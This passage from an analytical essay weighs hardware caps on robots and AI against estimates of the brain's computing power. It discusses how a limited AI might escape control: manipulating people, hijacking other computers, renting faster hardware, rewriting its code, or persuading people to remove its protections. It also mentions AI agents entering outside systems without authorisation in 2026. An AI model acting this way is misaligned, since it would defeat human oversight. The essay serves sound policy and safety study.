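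The estimates come from chip specifications, and measured delays are longer. In tests reported in *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026), four robot models took 117 to 396 ms on NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a powerful desktop chip, and 304 to 2,603 ms on Jetson AGX Orin, the predecessor of Jetson Thor. Tasks that involve a lot of contact typically need a new command every 33 ms, so neither chip was fast enough to calculate each command separately. Networks can also be slower than the table suggests. *vla.cpp* (2026) describes controlling a real robot arm from other computers. In two of the set-ups, the network accounted for about 161 ms, or eight cycles at 50 Hz.

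To cope with such delays, the model sends the robot a "chunk" of several future actions at once, and the robot carries them out while it waits for the next chunk. A chunk of 25 actions at 50 Hz lasts half a second, long enough to cover even the slow cloud's delay in the table. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) compares this method with the simpler one of standing still until the next chunk arrives. It gives measured inference times of 150 and 206 ms for two common models.

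While the robot waits, it carries out actions chosen from an older image, so if someone moves the cup in the meantime, the hand continues towards where the cup was. With longer chunks, the model runs less often, but the robot responds to change later. Sending only the slow part of the work to a remote computer can reduce the problem. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a system in which a large model plans in the cloud, while a small model on the robot combines the latest plan with the current camera image. During training, the large model receives images with random delays, so the small model learns to work with plans that are slightly out of date.

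### What would move to a data centre

System 0, which controls balance, has to run on board the robot. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, there and back included, so a computer more than 100 kilometres away could not answer within System 0's 1 ms cycle even if it calculated instantly. Over Wi-Fi, the network alone takes 5 ms. System 1's movement commands, due every 5 ms, are a borderline case and would have to be sent in chunks over a good local connection. System 2 has 110 ms or more, which is enough for every connection in the table except the slow cloud. Planning a task that lasts several minutes can tolerate an even longer delay.

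A limit on a robot's chips would therefore remove only functions that are too large for the legal chip and too urgent to run on a remote computer. A robot under a strict limit might react too slowly to a falling glass but could still discuss chemistry or plan a day's work. Most of the skills on Bostrom's list, such as strategy and hacking, also work with a delay, and they do not require a robot.

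Companies already divide the work this way. SiliconANGLE reports that developers reach Google's planning model ER 2 through Google Cloud, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims that the model responds in under a second. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which turns images and instructions into movement. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* says that this model runs on cloud servers. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot in which a humanoid robot using the model sorted metal brackets into trays on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. The company reported a success rate of 96 per cent, which nobody outside it has verified. If cloud servers do most of the computing for such a robot, removing half the transistors from its body might make little difference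 to its work.

A person can also control a robot remotely. The American firm 1X offered a home robot for $20,000 on the understanding that its employees would take remote control for tasks the software couldn't handle. Under remote control, the robot can do what its operator can do through its cameras and hands, regardless of how many transistors it contains.

### Skills learned on larger machines

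A robot with weak chips can also benefit from large computers without connecting to them while it works, because they can train the weights it runs. Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel virtual environments and over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. The robot doesn't need the training hardware afterwards. At two bytes per weight, the finished controller takes up 20 megabytes, and Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

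A new robot has less to learn when its model can draw on what was learned elsewhere. The slow model in Helix began as a publicly available model trained on internet text and images, so Figure needed only about 500 hours of recordings of people operating robots. Parada says the on-board Gemini model usually adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. For Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind used its large language model Gemini 4 Argon to build thousands of simulations from a real scene.

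A rule that covered only robots would not limit these training computers. Robots could become more skilled each year with the same chips, and owners could upgrade old ones by copying a file. To prevent this, the rule would also have to cover the training computers, which are much the same machines that train every other kind of AI.

On-board chips still limit how large the copied model can be, and larger models usually generalise better to new situations. But a smaller model may lose little on manual tasks. Roth (2025), in *Google DeepMind’s optimized AI model runs directly on robots*, reports that Google's first on-board model was similar in dexterity to the flagship model released three months earlier.

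### Many weak robots together

Robots can cooperate by sharing tasks or by sharing their processors. Figure demonstrated task-sharing with two robots that put away groceries together. They ran the same weights, and one passed items to the other in response to ordinary instructions. Google's ER 2 lets different types of robot pass jobs to one another, so a wheeled robot can work on flat floors and a humanoid on uneven ones. In both cases, the group can do things that no single robot can, although each robot stays within its own hardware limit.

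Sharing processors would let robots run a model too large for any one of them. A language model consists of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the one before, so each robot could hold a few layers and pass the list along. Suppose each of ten robots has 4 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 50 gigabytes per second. A model with 70 billion 4-bit weights fills 35 gigabytes, or 3.5 gigabytes per robot. For every token, the robots take turns reading their shares, which takes 70 ms each and 700 ms in total. Passing the list ten times over fast Wi-Fi adds perhaps 26 ms. A 500-token answer then takes about six minutes. One robot working alone, with the weights on a solid-state drive, would need almost an hour.

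This is an illustration, and the demonstrations by Figure and Google do not involve pooled processors. Pooling of this kind gives a single user more memory but not more speed, because only one robot works on a given token at a time. With ten questions in progress, all ten robots could work at once and produce about ten times as much text. The group would be too slow to steer an arm, but it would suit planning. A cupboard full of legal chips would do the same job as the robots, so the proposed treaties to cap computing have to deal with clusters.

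### Robots without a network

Premise 2 is much more plausible for a robot with no connection. An offline robot can't make up for slow chips by taking longer, because the objects around it keep moving. On a Jetson AGX Orin, the slowest of the four models in *Beyond LLM Serving* could compute a new response only about once every two and a half seconds. A robot that slow might stack boxes in a quiet room but could not safely work in a crowd.

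Makers also pay for strong on-board chips, which they presumably would not do if the network could replace them. Figure put a second graphics module in its second robot and got three times the inference speed of the first, according to NVIDIA's *Figure Unveils Next-Gen Conversational Humanoid Robot With 3x AI Computing*. Networks fail, and *Habilis-β* (2026) says a main reason to run a robot's model locally is to avoid depending on them. Mines, farms and battlefields often have poor connections, so a limit on on-board chips would have a real effect on robots there.

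A ban on connections to outside computers would forbid cloud-based models such as Gemini Robotics 2.5. Inspectors would have to check for radios as well as transistors, since some robot hardware, such as Jetson Thor's developer kit, comes with Wi-Fi installed. Software might also find connections that its owners never intended. AI agents reached outside computer systems without authorisation in 2026, so regulators cannot assume that a machine meant to be isolated will stay that way.

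Robots also have limits unrelated to transistor counts, such as battery capacity. In a briefing reported in CRN Asia's *Nvidia brings Blackwell to Jetson Edge computers for GenAI-powered robots*, NVIDIA said most humanoid robot companies were using up to 1,000 watts for computing. At that rate, computing alone would drain a 2 kilowatt-hour battery in two hours. This limit, too, favours remote computing, because a radio link to a data centre can use far less power than the calculations it replaces.

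Motors and wiring are harder to move out of the robot. Friedrich (2026), in *AI can’t outrun a humanoid’s hardware*, points out that a humanoid with 30 or more joints must carry a motor, sensors and electronics for each one, while a factory arm can keep much of its equipment in a cabinet. Designers save weight by raising the voltage. For the same power, going from 12 to 48 volts cuts the current to a quarter and the heat lost in a wire to a sixteenth, because that loss grows with the square of the current. Space inside the joints is still tight, above all in the hands. Friedrich works for a company that makes such parts, but the physics he describes is standard.

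Hands remain difficult for robots, as results from Google DeepMind show. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that a humanoid with five-fingered hands succeeded in 36 per cent of attempts to screw in a light bulb and 40 per cent of attempts to close a zip-lock bag. A robot with simple two-fingered grippers succeeded in 74 to 90 per cent of its tasks, though these were different and probably easier. Some of the difficulty is in the software, since Gemini Robotics 2.5 raised success rates by 30 to 100 per cent over earlier versions within a few months, by the company's own figures.

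Brooks thinks the obstacle is touch. Human fingers collect information that engineers have no good way to record, so he doubts that robots can learn to use their hands from video, and he expects humanoids to fall well short of human dexterity. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the robot maker Agility Robotics, replied that general-purpose robots can be valuable without matching human hands. If Brooks is right, clumsy robot hands might preserve some manual jobs for years, but they would not slow down a program that does office work or breaks into computers from a data centre.

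## How much hardware it takes to match a human

Premise 3 is that some level of hardware keeps a machine behind people. To choose that level, a legislator would need to know how much computing power human abilities require. The brain is the only system known to have all of those abilities, so most attempts to find out start by estimating the brain's computing power. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's advice to hold machines at or below human levels also depends on such an estimate.

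### Neurons and transistors

Comparing the number of transistors in a chip with the number of neurons in the brain can't show how much hardware it takes to match a human, because a transistor and a neuron do very different amounts of work. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry most of its signals. NVIDIA's Rubin has 336 billion transistors, almost four times as many.

A transistor responds to one signal, while a neuron typically receives signals from other neurons through 1,000 to 10,000 contacts, called synapses. Each signal raises or lowers the neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, or weight. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre. The spike releases chemicals at the synapses with the next neurons. The weights change with experience, and many neuroscientists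 think the brain stores most of what it learns in them.

Transistors are much faster than neurons, however. An average neuron probably fires once a second or less, while a chip's clock ticks more than a billion times a second. If memory could supply the data fast enough, a single arithmetic unit made of a few thousand transistors could do the additions for a billion synapses that each receive one spike per second.

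A fair comparison therefore has to use operations per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts. The question makes sense even if the brain does nothing like arithmetic. Carlsmith compares it to working out how many bricks would do the job of a steel bridge.

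### Scaling up from the retina

One method takes a part of the brain whose job engineers can already do with a computer, and scales up. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it does so about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes:

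1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second for the whole brain. Grace (2015) converted this to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, using the typical ratio between the two measures in real computers.

Scaling by the number of neurons instead of by size gives a total ten times lower, as Moravec recalls from his earlier work in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. The retina may also be unrepresentative of the brain. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, thought that any error would make the estimate too high. He expected the rest of the brain to be more wasteful than the retina, because detecting edges is a simple task that evolution has had a long time to refine. Carlsmith gives the method less weight, partly because it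 is uncertain how much computing would fully reproduce what the retina does. Some recent neural network models of retinal cells imply higher figures.

### Counting synapses and spikes

The more common method counts the signals that pass through synapses and assigns each one a cost:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

To do one calculation in full, take 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10^14 synapses. If each receives one spike per second, 10^14 spikes arrive every second. At 10 operations per spike, the total is 10^15 operations per second. Bostrom and Carlsmith used these figures:

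| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per spike | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, low | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| Carlsmith, high | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

Bostrom rounded his total to 10^17 and called it an upper figure because the true value "might be much lower". The five operations he counts per signal are five bits of information, so his unit is not quite a FLOP.

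The largest disagreement is about how often neurons fire. Bostrom assumed 100 times a second, which some neurons can reach, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all of them to sustain that rate. According to a calculation that Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings may also overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. With one spike per second instead of 100, Bostrom's total falls to 2.5 × 10^15.

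It is less certain how much computation each spike requires. In the simplest model, each spike takes one operation, adding the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving neuron. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits of precision would be enough. But the effect of a real spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one researcher allows 40 operations to model this. Carlsmith's high estimate is 100 operations, to allow for other details.

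The hardware must also compute whether each neuron fires. A simple mathematical model of a neuron takes 5 to 13 operations per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, while a detailed one takes about 10^17. Learning might double the total, according to several experts Carlsmith consulted. Carlsmith therefore considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s a plausible range for how much would be enough to match the brain. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is sufficient, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

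Some estimates are much higher. Dettmers (2015) argues that parts of a neuron process a great deal of information even when the neuron doesn't fire, and Carlsmith reports that Dettmers's estimate comes to about 10^21 FLOP/s. Physics makes it hard for the brain to do much more than that, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain's 20 watts is enough for roughly 10^22 erasures a second.

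The table below converts the estimates into hardware, using Rubin's 16-bit speed of about 12 TFLOP/s per billion transistors. It counts only processor transistors.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Processor transistors | Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 0.8 billion | 1/400 |
| Moravec, converted by Grace | 3 × 10^13 | 2.5 billion | 1/130 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 83 billion | 1/4 |
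| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 8.3 trillion | 25 |
| Dettmers | 10^21 | 83,000 trillion | 250,000 |

A single H100, a chip from 2022, reaches Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. If Dettmers is right, matching one brain would take six data centres of 100 megawatts each. A legislator setting the limit at "one brain" would have to choose among estimates that differ by a factor of up to a hundred million.

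Better neuroscience could narrow the range, but neuroscientists are far from settling the question. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of Carlsmith's report, though, nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm in a wide variety of situations.

### Would a gaming PC be enough?

A computer also needs memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes in total. Storing that in DRAM takes 800 trillion transistors, about as many as there are in the stacked memory of five cabinets of Rubin chips. On this estimate, memory is a much harder requirement to meet than speed.

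The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks both requirements are far lower. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC with NVIDIA's RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed. By "human-level" he meant as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he allowed programmers a few years to make the method efficient. The card has 76 billion transistors and 24 gigabytes of memory.

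To estimate the speed needed, Byrnes used Carlsmith's method with lower values of at most 10^14 spikes arriving at synapses per second and one operation per spike. He then argued that a program can do what neurons do without simulating them. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which takes vastly longer. Similarly, a Nintendo console from 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz, and reproducing it perfectly in 2011 took a PC running at 3,000 megahertz. But in the 1990s, PCs running at 25 megahertz could play the same games using imperfect copies of the console. Byrnes guessed that not simulating neurons would save a factor of about 100, though he admitted he had no justification for the number. He concluded that 10^14 FLOP/s was a very conservative upper bound, and the RTX 4090 reaches 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

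Byrnes argued that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes, because many synapses hold copies of the same information. Storing 100 bits every second for 25 years comes to about that much. The card can read 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second. In 2024 he raised the figure to 100 gigabytes, which is more than the card's memory can hold, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his 75 per cent estimate, partly because a person uses only a small part of their knowledge at any moment.

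A commenter on the post objected that graphics cards are badly suited to brain-like calculations. The brain's network is sparse: each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. A graphics card reaches its top speed only on dense grids of numbers, so to run a sparse network it would fill the gaps with zeros and spend most of its time multiplying them. The commenter put the real requirement at about 10^17 FLOP/s of dense arithmetic. Memory speed is also a problem. If each operation needs a new byte from memory, 10^14 operations per second require 10^14 bytes per second, which takes 100 cards. Those cards would hold only 2.4 terabytes, and storing every synapse at one byte each would take more than 4,000 cards.

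Byrnes replied that a machine need not copy the brain's layout, and cited OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 as evidence. He estimated that GPT-3 uses about a tenth as many operations to process a word as the brain's language areas use for a comparable thought. The commenter thought the two were about equal, and pointed out that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much text. In the commenter's view, the brain's large, sparse network lets people learn from so few examples, so a machine that learned as well might need one too.

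If the commenter is right, the requirement rises from one gaming PC to between a hundred and a few thousand. That would matter to a hobbyist, but a company could easily buy a few thousand. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were more cautious than Byrnes. Their median estimate was that an AI on a par with people would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, which is still only 75 Rubin chips. Byrnes's main doubt was that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with far more hardware.

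### Cogliati's ladder

Joshua Cogliati asked which computers are too weak to be dangerous. Nuclear engineers can calculate how much uranium it is safe to keep in one place, and he wanted a similar calculation for computers. His *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* ranks five machines. The table below adds a last column with the number of transistors needed to hold each machine's memory in DRAM.

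| Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory | Cogliati's verdict | Memory transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer | 25 thousand | 64 KiB | Almost certainly safe | 0.5 million |
| Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer | 160 million | 8 MiB | Probably safe | 67 million |
| Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap hobby computer | 13.5 billion | 4 GiB | Unknown | 34 billion |
| IBM's Watson, as of 2011 | 80 trillion | 16 TiB | Probably dangerous | 141 trillion |
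| A top-ten supercomputer | 60,000 trillion | 1,000 TiB | Almost certainly dangerous | 8,800 trillion |

He is sure that one machine is safe and that another, 2.4 trillion times faster, is dangerous. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they would take 82 years to cross that gap. The machines he considers "probably safe" and "probably dangerous" still differ in speed by a factor of half a million.

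Cogliati bases his case for the Commodore 64 on its limited memory. He considers three ways a program could escape human control, which are manipulating people, manipulating the physical world, and taking over other computers. The first requires fluent language. A typical adult knows about 20,000 words, but a list of just 10,000, without definitions, takes up 75,880 bytes, more than the machine's 65,536. The second requires predicting what will happen, which he tests with a simulation of molecules. If each molecule needs nine four-byte numbers and the program stores both the starting and ending states, a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 molecules takes 72,000 bytes, which is also more than the machine has.

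The argument is persuasive for fluent conversation, but it does not cover every danger. A fraudster can do a lot with 2,000 words, and compression would make room for more. Most plans would not require simulating molecules either, since people build bombs without it. The argument is weakest on the third route, because malicious software can be tiny. The Slammer worm of 2003 was 376 bytes long and infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. It was not an AGI, since it could do only what its author had written, but a small program that takes over larger computers is no longer limited by the memory of the computer it started on. Cogliati recognizes this and recommends a Commodore 64 without a network. He also warns that a disk drive under the computer's control would count as additional memory.

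His evidence for the Cray-1 is historical. Programmers have had that much computing power on their desks since the late 1990s, and none has produced an AGI. Evolution has not produced a general intelligence at that scale either (a fruit fly's brain has about 50 million synapses). These facts show that a dangerous program of this size is hard to find, not that none exists. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has guessed, without offering a calculation, that human programmers might eventually fit an AGI on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes doubts a bolder version of the claim, that a superintelligence could fit a human-level mind onto a PC chip from 1982. That chip can address only 16 megabytes, which Byrnes suspects is too little to hold what a person needs to know.

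Cogliati bases the dangerous end of the range on an estimate that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second, and triples it to be safe. The estimate assumes that each of 100 trillion synapses does 200 calculations a second. If each did one a second, which is closer to the firing rates Carlsmith uses, the estimate would fall to 10^14, about the speed of Watson or a single RTX 4090.

Cogliati suggests setting the legal limit at least a thousand times below the level believed to be safe, because people can connect many small computers. If the Cray-1 marks the safe level, each machine could have at most 160,000 FLOP/s, about as much as six Commodore 64s.

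### Why the brain is not a safe ceiling

Even if neuroscientists settled on 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, a limit just below that might not keep machines behind people. That much computing would be enough to match a human, but less might be enough too. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that you can build a bridge with that many but not whether you could build one with half as many.

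A machine may be able to match a human with less computing than a brain does. Science and programming are too recent for natural selection to have adapted the brain to them much. A brain also uses part of its capacity for things a machine may not need, such as smell. Some of its structure may just compensate for the slowness of nerves. Byrnes thinks this is true of the entire cerebellum, which contains at least half of the brain's neurons. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has pointed out that a program can beat people at chess with far less computing than an insect's brain does.

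Christiano also gave Carlsmith the best argument on the other side. The brain can do so many different tasks that some of them probably use most of its resources and are done about as efficiently as possible. If so, a machine with much less computing power than the brain would fail at some tasks. But those might not include hacking or strategy, where a slow machine could also compensate by taking longer.

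### Machines and people in 2026

Carlsmith's examples of what a brain can do include getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind came close to that in a similar contest for school pupils, the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit. That was enough for a gold medal, though a few of the pupils solved all six.

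Machines did much worse in 2026 on things most people find easy, such as counting objects. Google DeepMind's five-fingered humanoid failed most of its attempts to screw in a light bulb or close a zip-lock bag, tasks most adults manage nearly every time. But AI agents were good enough at hacking to break into outside computer systems.

Machines also learn far less efficiently than humans. If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in its first twenty years. The largest AI training runs of 2025 probably used over 150 times as many, and the resulting models still lacked some abilities of a twenty-year-old.

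Once trained, however, a model can run on little hardware. The 70-billion-weight model on NVIDIA's Jetson Thor produces 12.6 tokens per second, which is faster than a person can speak. At two operations per weight for each token, this takes about 1.8 trillion operations per second, less than a fifth of the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range for the brain. The model writes fluently and can supply more facts than any person knows, though it does not match a person overall.

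Freezing hardware at its 2026 level would therefore leave machines ahead wherever they are ahead already. A limit that restored the human lead in those areas would have to remove hardware that people own and use. A limit of 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, corresponds to about 0.8 billion processor transistors at Rubin's ratio, while Apple's A17 Pro, a phone chip from 2023, has 19 billion. A machine held to that limit would still be fast enough to run the 70-billion-weight model if it had enough memory.

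A limit at the level of the Cray-1 would be far stricter. Cogliati compares the Cray-1's speed to that of Intel's Pentium Pro, a 1995 processor with 5.5 million transistors. A Pentium Pro with 8 MiB of DRAM would have about 73 million transistors, some 260 times fewer than the phone chip alone.

Cogliati accepts that manufacturers would have to stop making powerful chips and that governments would have to remove the existing ones. He expects an immediate ban to cause worldwide chaos, and thinks even a gradual one might create a black market. Byrnes noted in January 2023 that about 130,000 RTX 4090s had already been sold, apparently most of them to individuals. Cogliati, who was writing on a computer with 24 gigabytes of memory, said he would gladly exchange it for one with 512 kilobytes if that removed the danger from uncontrolled AI and nuclear weapons.

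## Building a machine too weak to outdo people

In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, Cogliati says the 512-kilobyte computer he would accept is more than adequate for basic word processing, spreadsheets and simple games, and could send text email over a slow connection. In *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?*, Cogliati (2025) is certain that an AGI with 64 KiB of total storage could not gain independence from people, and thinks it very unlikely that one with 2 MiB could.

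Premise 4, that a machine at a safe level is still worth having, is true of computers in general but harder to defend for the robots and AI systems the proposal is about. At 4 bits per weight, 512 kilobytes hold about a million weights, a tenth as many as the model that keeps Figure's robot balanced.

### Bostrom's dilemma

Bostrom discusses stunting, such as giving an AI slow hardware or little memory, in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence*, which is about controlling an AI whose goals may differ from those of its makers. His objection, as IEET summarises it, has the form of a dilemma:

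1. If the makers limit the AI too much, it is just one more dull program.
2. If they limit it too little, it can overcome the limit.
3. The right level between the two is hard to find.

Developers who rely on weak hardware to keep an AI behind humans will probably end up with a machine that is either useless or unsafe. An AI could overcome slow hardware by, for example, making its own program more efficient or renting faster computers online.

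The argument doesn't rule out a right level. Suppose an AI becomes useful at hardware level U and dangerous at level D. If U is below D, any limit between them gives a machine that is both useful and safe. Otherwise, no limit does. The closer U is to D, the harder such a limit is to find. A rough guess might be enough if D were a thousand times U, but if D were only twice U, a regulator would need far better estimates than neuroscientists have for the brain.

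Bostrom also considered limiting what the AI knows, for example by giving it only facts about peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins). He doubted this would be reliable either, because a very capable machine might infer a great deal about the rest of the world from a narrow set of facts or by reasoning alone.

*Superintelligence 13*, a page from an online reading group on the book, raises a different objection, that stunting may only delay the problem, because somebody less careful will build an unlimited AI that overtakes the limited one. The page also suggests that this might be too pessimistic, since a limited AI could be almost as useful as an unlimited one that shares its owners' goals, or could at least help people reach a more stable situation. But this reply depends on premise 4, because a machine too weak to be useful can't help anyone reach safety.

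Success could also lead other teams to weaken the limit. One member of the group pointed out that a stunted AI could do more without the limit. A rival team that hears of good results may decide the first team was too cautious, loosen the limit a little and gain an advantage. Other teams then do the same until one goes too far.

Another member suggested slowing the AI only for testing, running it a hundred times more slowly than a human brain while its makers examine it. Thinking that takes a human a day would take the AI over three months, so the makers would have time to notice a dangerous plan. This avoids the first half of the dilemma, because nobody needs the AI to be useful during the test. It leaves open how fast the AI should run afterwards.

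### Artificial stupidity

Trazzi and Yampolskiy tried to put numbers on the level in between. They took the term "artificial stupidity" from products that make mistakes on purpose. Video-game enemies miss their first shot so the player has time to react, and Google's telephone assistant Duplex said "uh" while booking an appointment, although it didn't need to. To make an AGI safer, Trazzi and Yampolskiy derived its limits from human ones. The table is based on the revised version of their paper, *Artificial Stupidity* (2020).

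| What they would limit | Human limit behind it | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The brain stores at most 10^15 bits | About 10^7 bits; more than "10 Gb" is unsafe |
| Working memory | People keep about seven items in mind | Two or three 64-bit pointers to items in storage |
| Memory access | People retrieve memories at a limited rate | Slower than people; no figure |
| Processing | The brain takes up to 100 ms over a complex image | An added delay that depends on the content |
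| Operations per second | The brain does at most 10^17 | Fewer than a person, but not as the only limit |

They give no figure for memory access because, as the 2018 version admits, nobody knows how much information the brain retrieves per second. For decisions, that version proposes a delay based on Hick's law, a finding from psychology that people take longer to choose when there are more options:

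decision time = a + b × log₂(number of equally likely options)

Here a and b are constants that psychologists measure. The logarithm is 1 for two options and 3 for eight, so the part of the delay that depends on the number of options triples.

The paper rejects limiting clock speed to the brain's rhythms of around 10 Hz. The brain does far more things at once than a computer with an ordinary design does, so at 10 Hz the computer would probably be too slow to show human-level intelligence in real time.

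The storage figure of 10^7 bits seems to rest on a misreading of Turing. Trazzi and Yampolskiy present it as his estimate of a practical capacity for passing the Turing test, and therefore for general intelligence. But in the passage they quote, Turing says he would be surprised if the test required more than 10^9 bits. He adds that 10^7 would be "a very practicable possibility even by present techniques", which describes what engineers could build in 1950. Even with the larger figure, he expected a machine only to fool an average questioner about 30 per cent of the time after five minutes, which requires much less than doing everything a person can do.

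A limit of 10^7 bits is 1.25 megabytes, less than the 2 MiB that Cogliati considers very probably too small for an AGI that could escape human control. It is also too small to store the balance model that Figure's robot uses to stand, which needs 160 million bits.

The working-memory limit is stricter still. Three 64-bit pointers take up 192 bits. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about 9 billion weights, one step in each layer produces 12,288 numbers, according to the Qwen team's technical summary. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up about 197,000 bits, a thousand times the limit. A program could write them to storage and read them back a few at a time, but under the proposal writing to storage would be slow too, which would leave the machine on the useless side of Bostrom's dilemma.

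Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede four limitations in the 2018 version:

- The approach assumes that the first AGI will imitate the brain with neural networks.
- It may be very difficult to stop the AGI from improving its own hardware or software, and doing so may conflict with keeping it open to correction by people.
- It may be impossible for an AI to have general intelligence under such heavy constraints.
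- Nobody could develop the design into a safe superintelligence.

The third concession comes close to giving up premise 4. The second is about whether the limits would last. The authors would encrypt the AGI's code or forbid the AGI to rewrite it. They argue that the AGI could not talk people into removing these protections, because it would be no cleverer than a human. This answer is weak, because human fraudsters persuade people to hand over passwords and money every day.

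The 2018 version also proposed building human biases into the AGI. One was the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their plans will take. This was supposed to undermine any plan to seize control, but it would presumably also undermine the plans the owner wanted.

### What fits in ten gigabytes

The authors' upper limit for storage is easier to test once its unit is clear. They write "Gb", which normally stands for gigabits, and a gigabit is an eighth of a gigabyte. The 2018 version confuses the two when it estimates the price of the brain's storage. It multiplies 10^15 bits, or a million gigabits, by $0.05 to get $50,000, but its source gives the price per gigabyte, so the answer should have been $6,250.

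They chose the limit because the compressed text of English Wikipedia took up about 12 "Gb". That figure is probably in gigabytes, which would make the limit 10 gigabytes. If they meant gigabits, the limit is only 1.25 gigabytes. The table below compares both readings of the limit with four models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. The scores come from a general index of AI ability by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company.

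| Model | Weights (billion) | Storage at 4 bits per weight | Score | Fits in 1.25 GB? | Fits in 10 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 | 0.4 GB | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2 | 1 GB | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 | 2 GB | 27 | No | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 | 4.5 GB | 32 | No | Yes |

The best legal model in this family therefore scores 16 or 32, depending on whether the limit is in bits or bytes. Real 4-bit files are slightly larger than the sizes in the table, and compressing the weights may lower the scores a little.

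Qwen reports that the largest of the four models scores 81.7 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has about thirteen times as many weights, scores 80.1 per cent. When researchers introduced the test in 2023, people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant subject scored about 65 per cent on a larger set of its questions. Even bigger models may fit. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights in two compressed versions of 5.9 and 3.9 gigabytes, and the company claims that the smaller one runs on an iPhone 17 Pro.

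By the paper's standard, a 10-gigabyte machine is almost superintelligent because it could nearly hold an encyclopaedia. That standard is too strict, because a machine also needs to be able to use the facts it stores. Someone who carries Wikipedia on their phone can look up a great many facts, but that doesn't make them superintelligent.

A small model can be useful well below that limit. In *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, Lasn (2026) ran the same 87 checks on three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop. The smallest model passed 80, only four fewer than the largest, whose file was three times the size. The checks were mostly routine office and programming jobs, such as extracting data from sentences, and harder work would probably widen the gap.

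Models of this size seem to fall between the two halves of Bostrom's dilemma. They are much more useful than a dull program, and there is no good evidence that one running alone on a laptop could overpower anyone. Premise 4 is therefore plausible for 2026, although whether it holds depends on the software available. The best model of about this size in the previous Qwen generation scored 17 or 18 on the same index.

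### Speed and quality of thought

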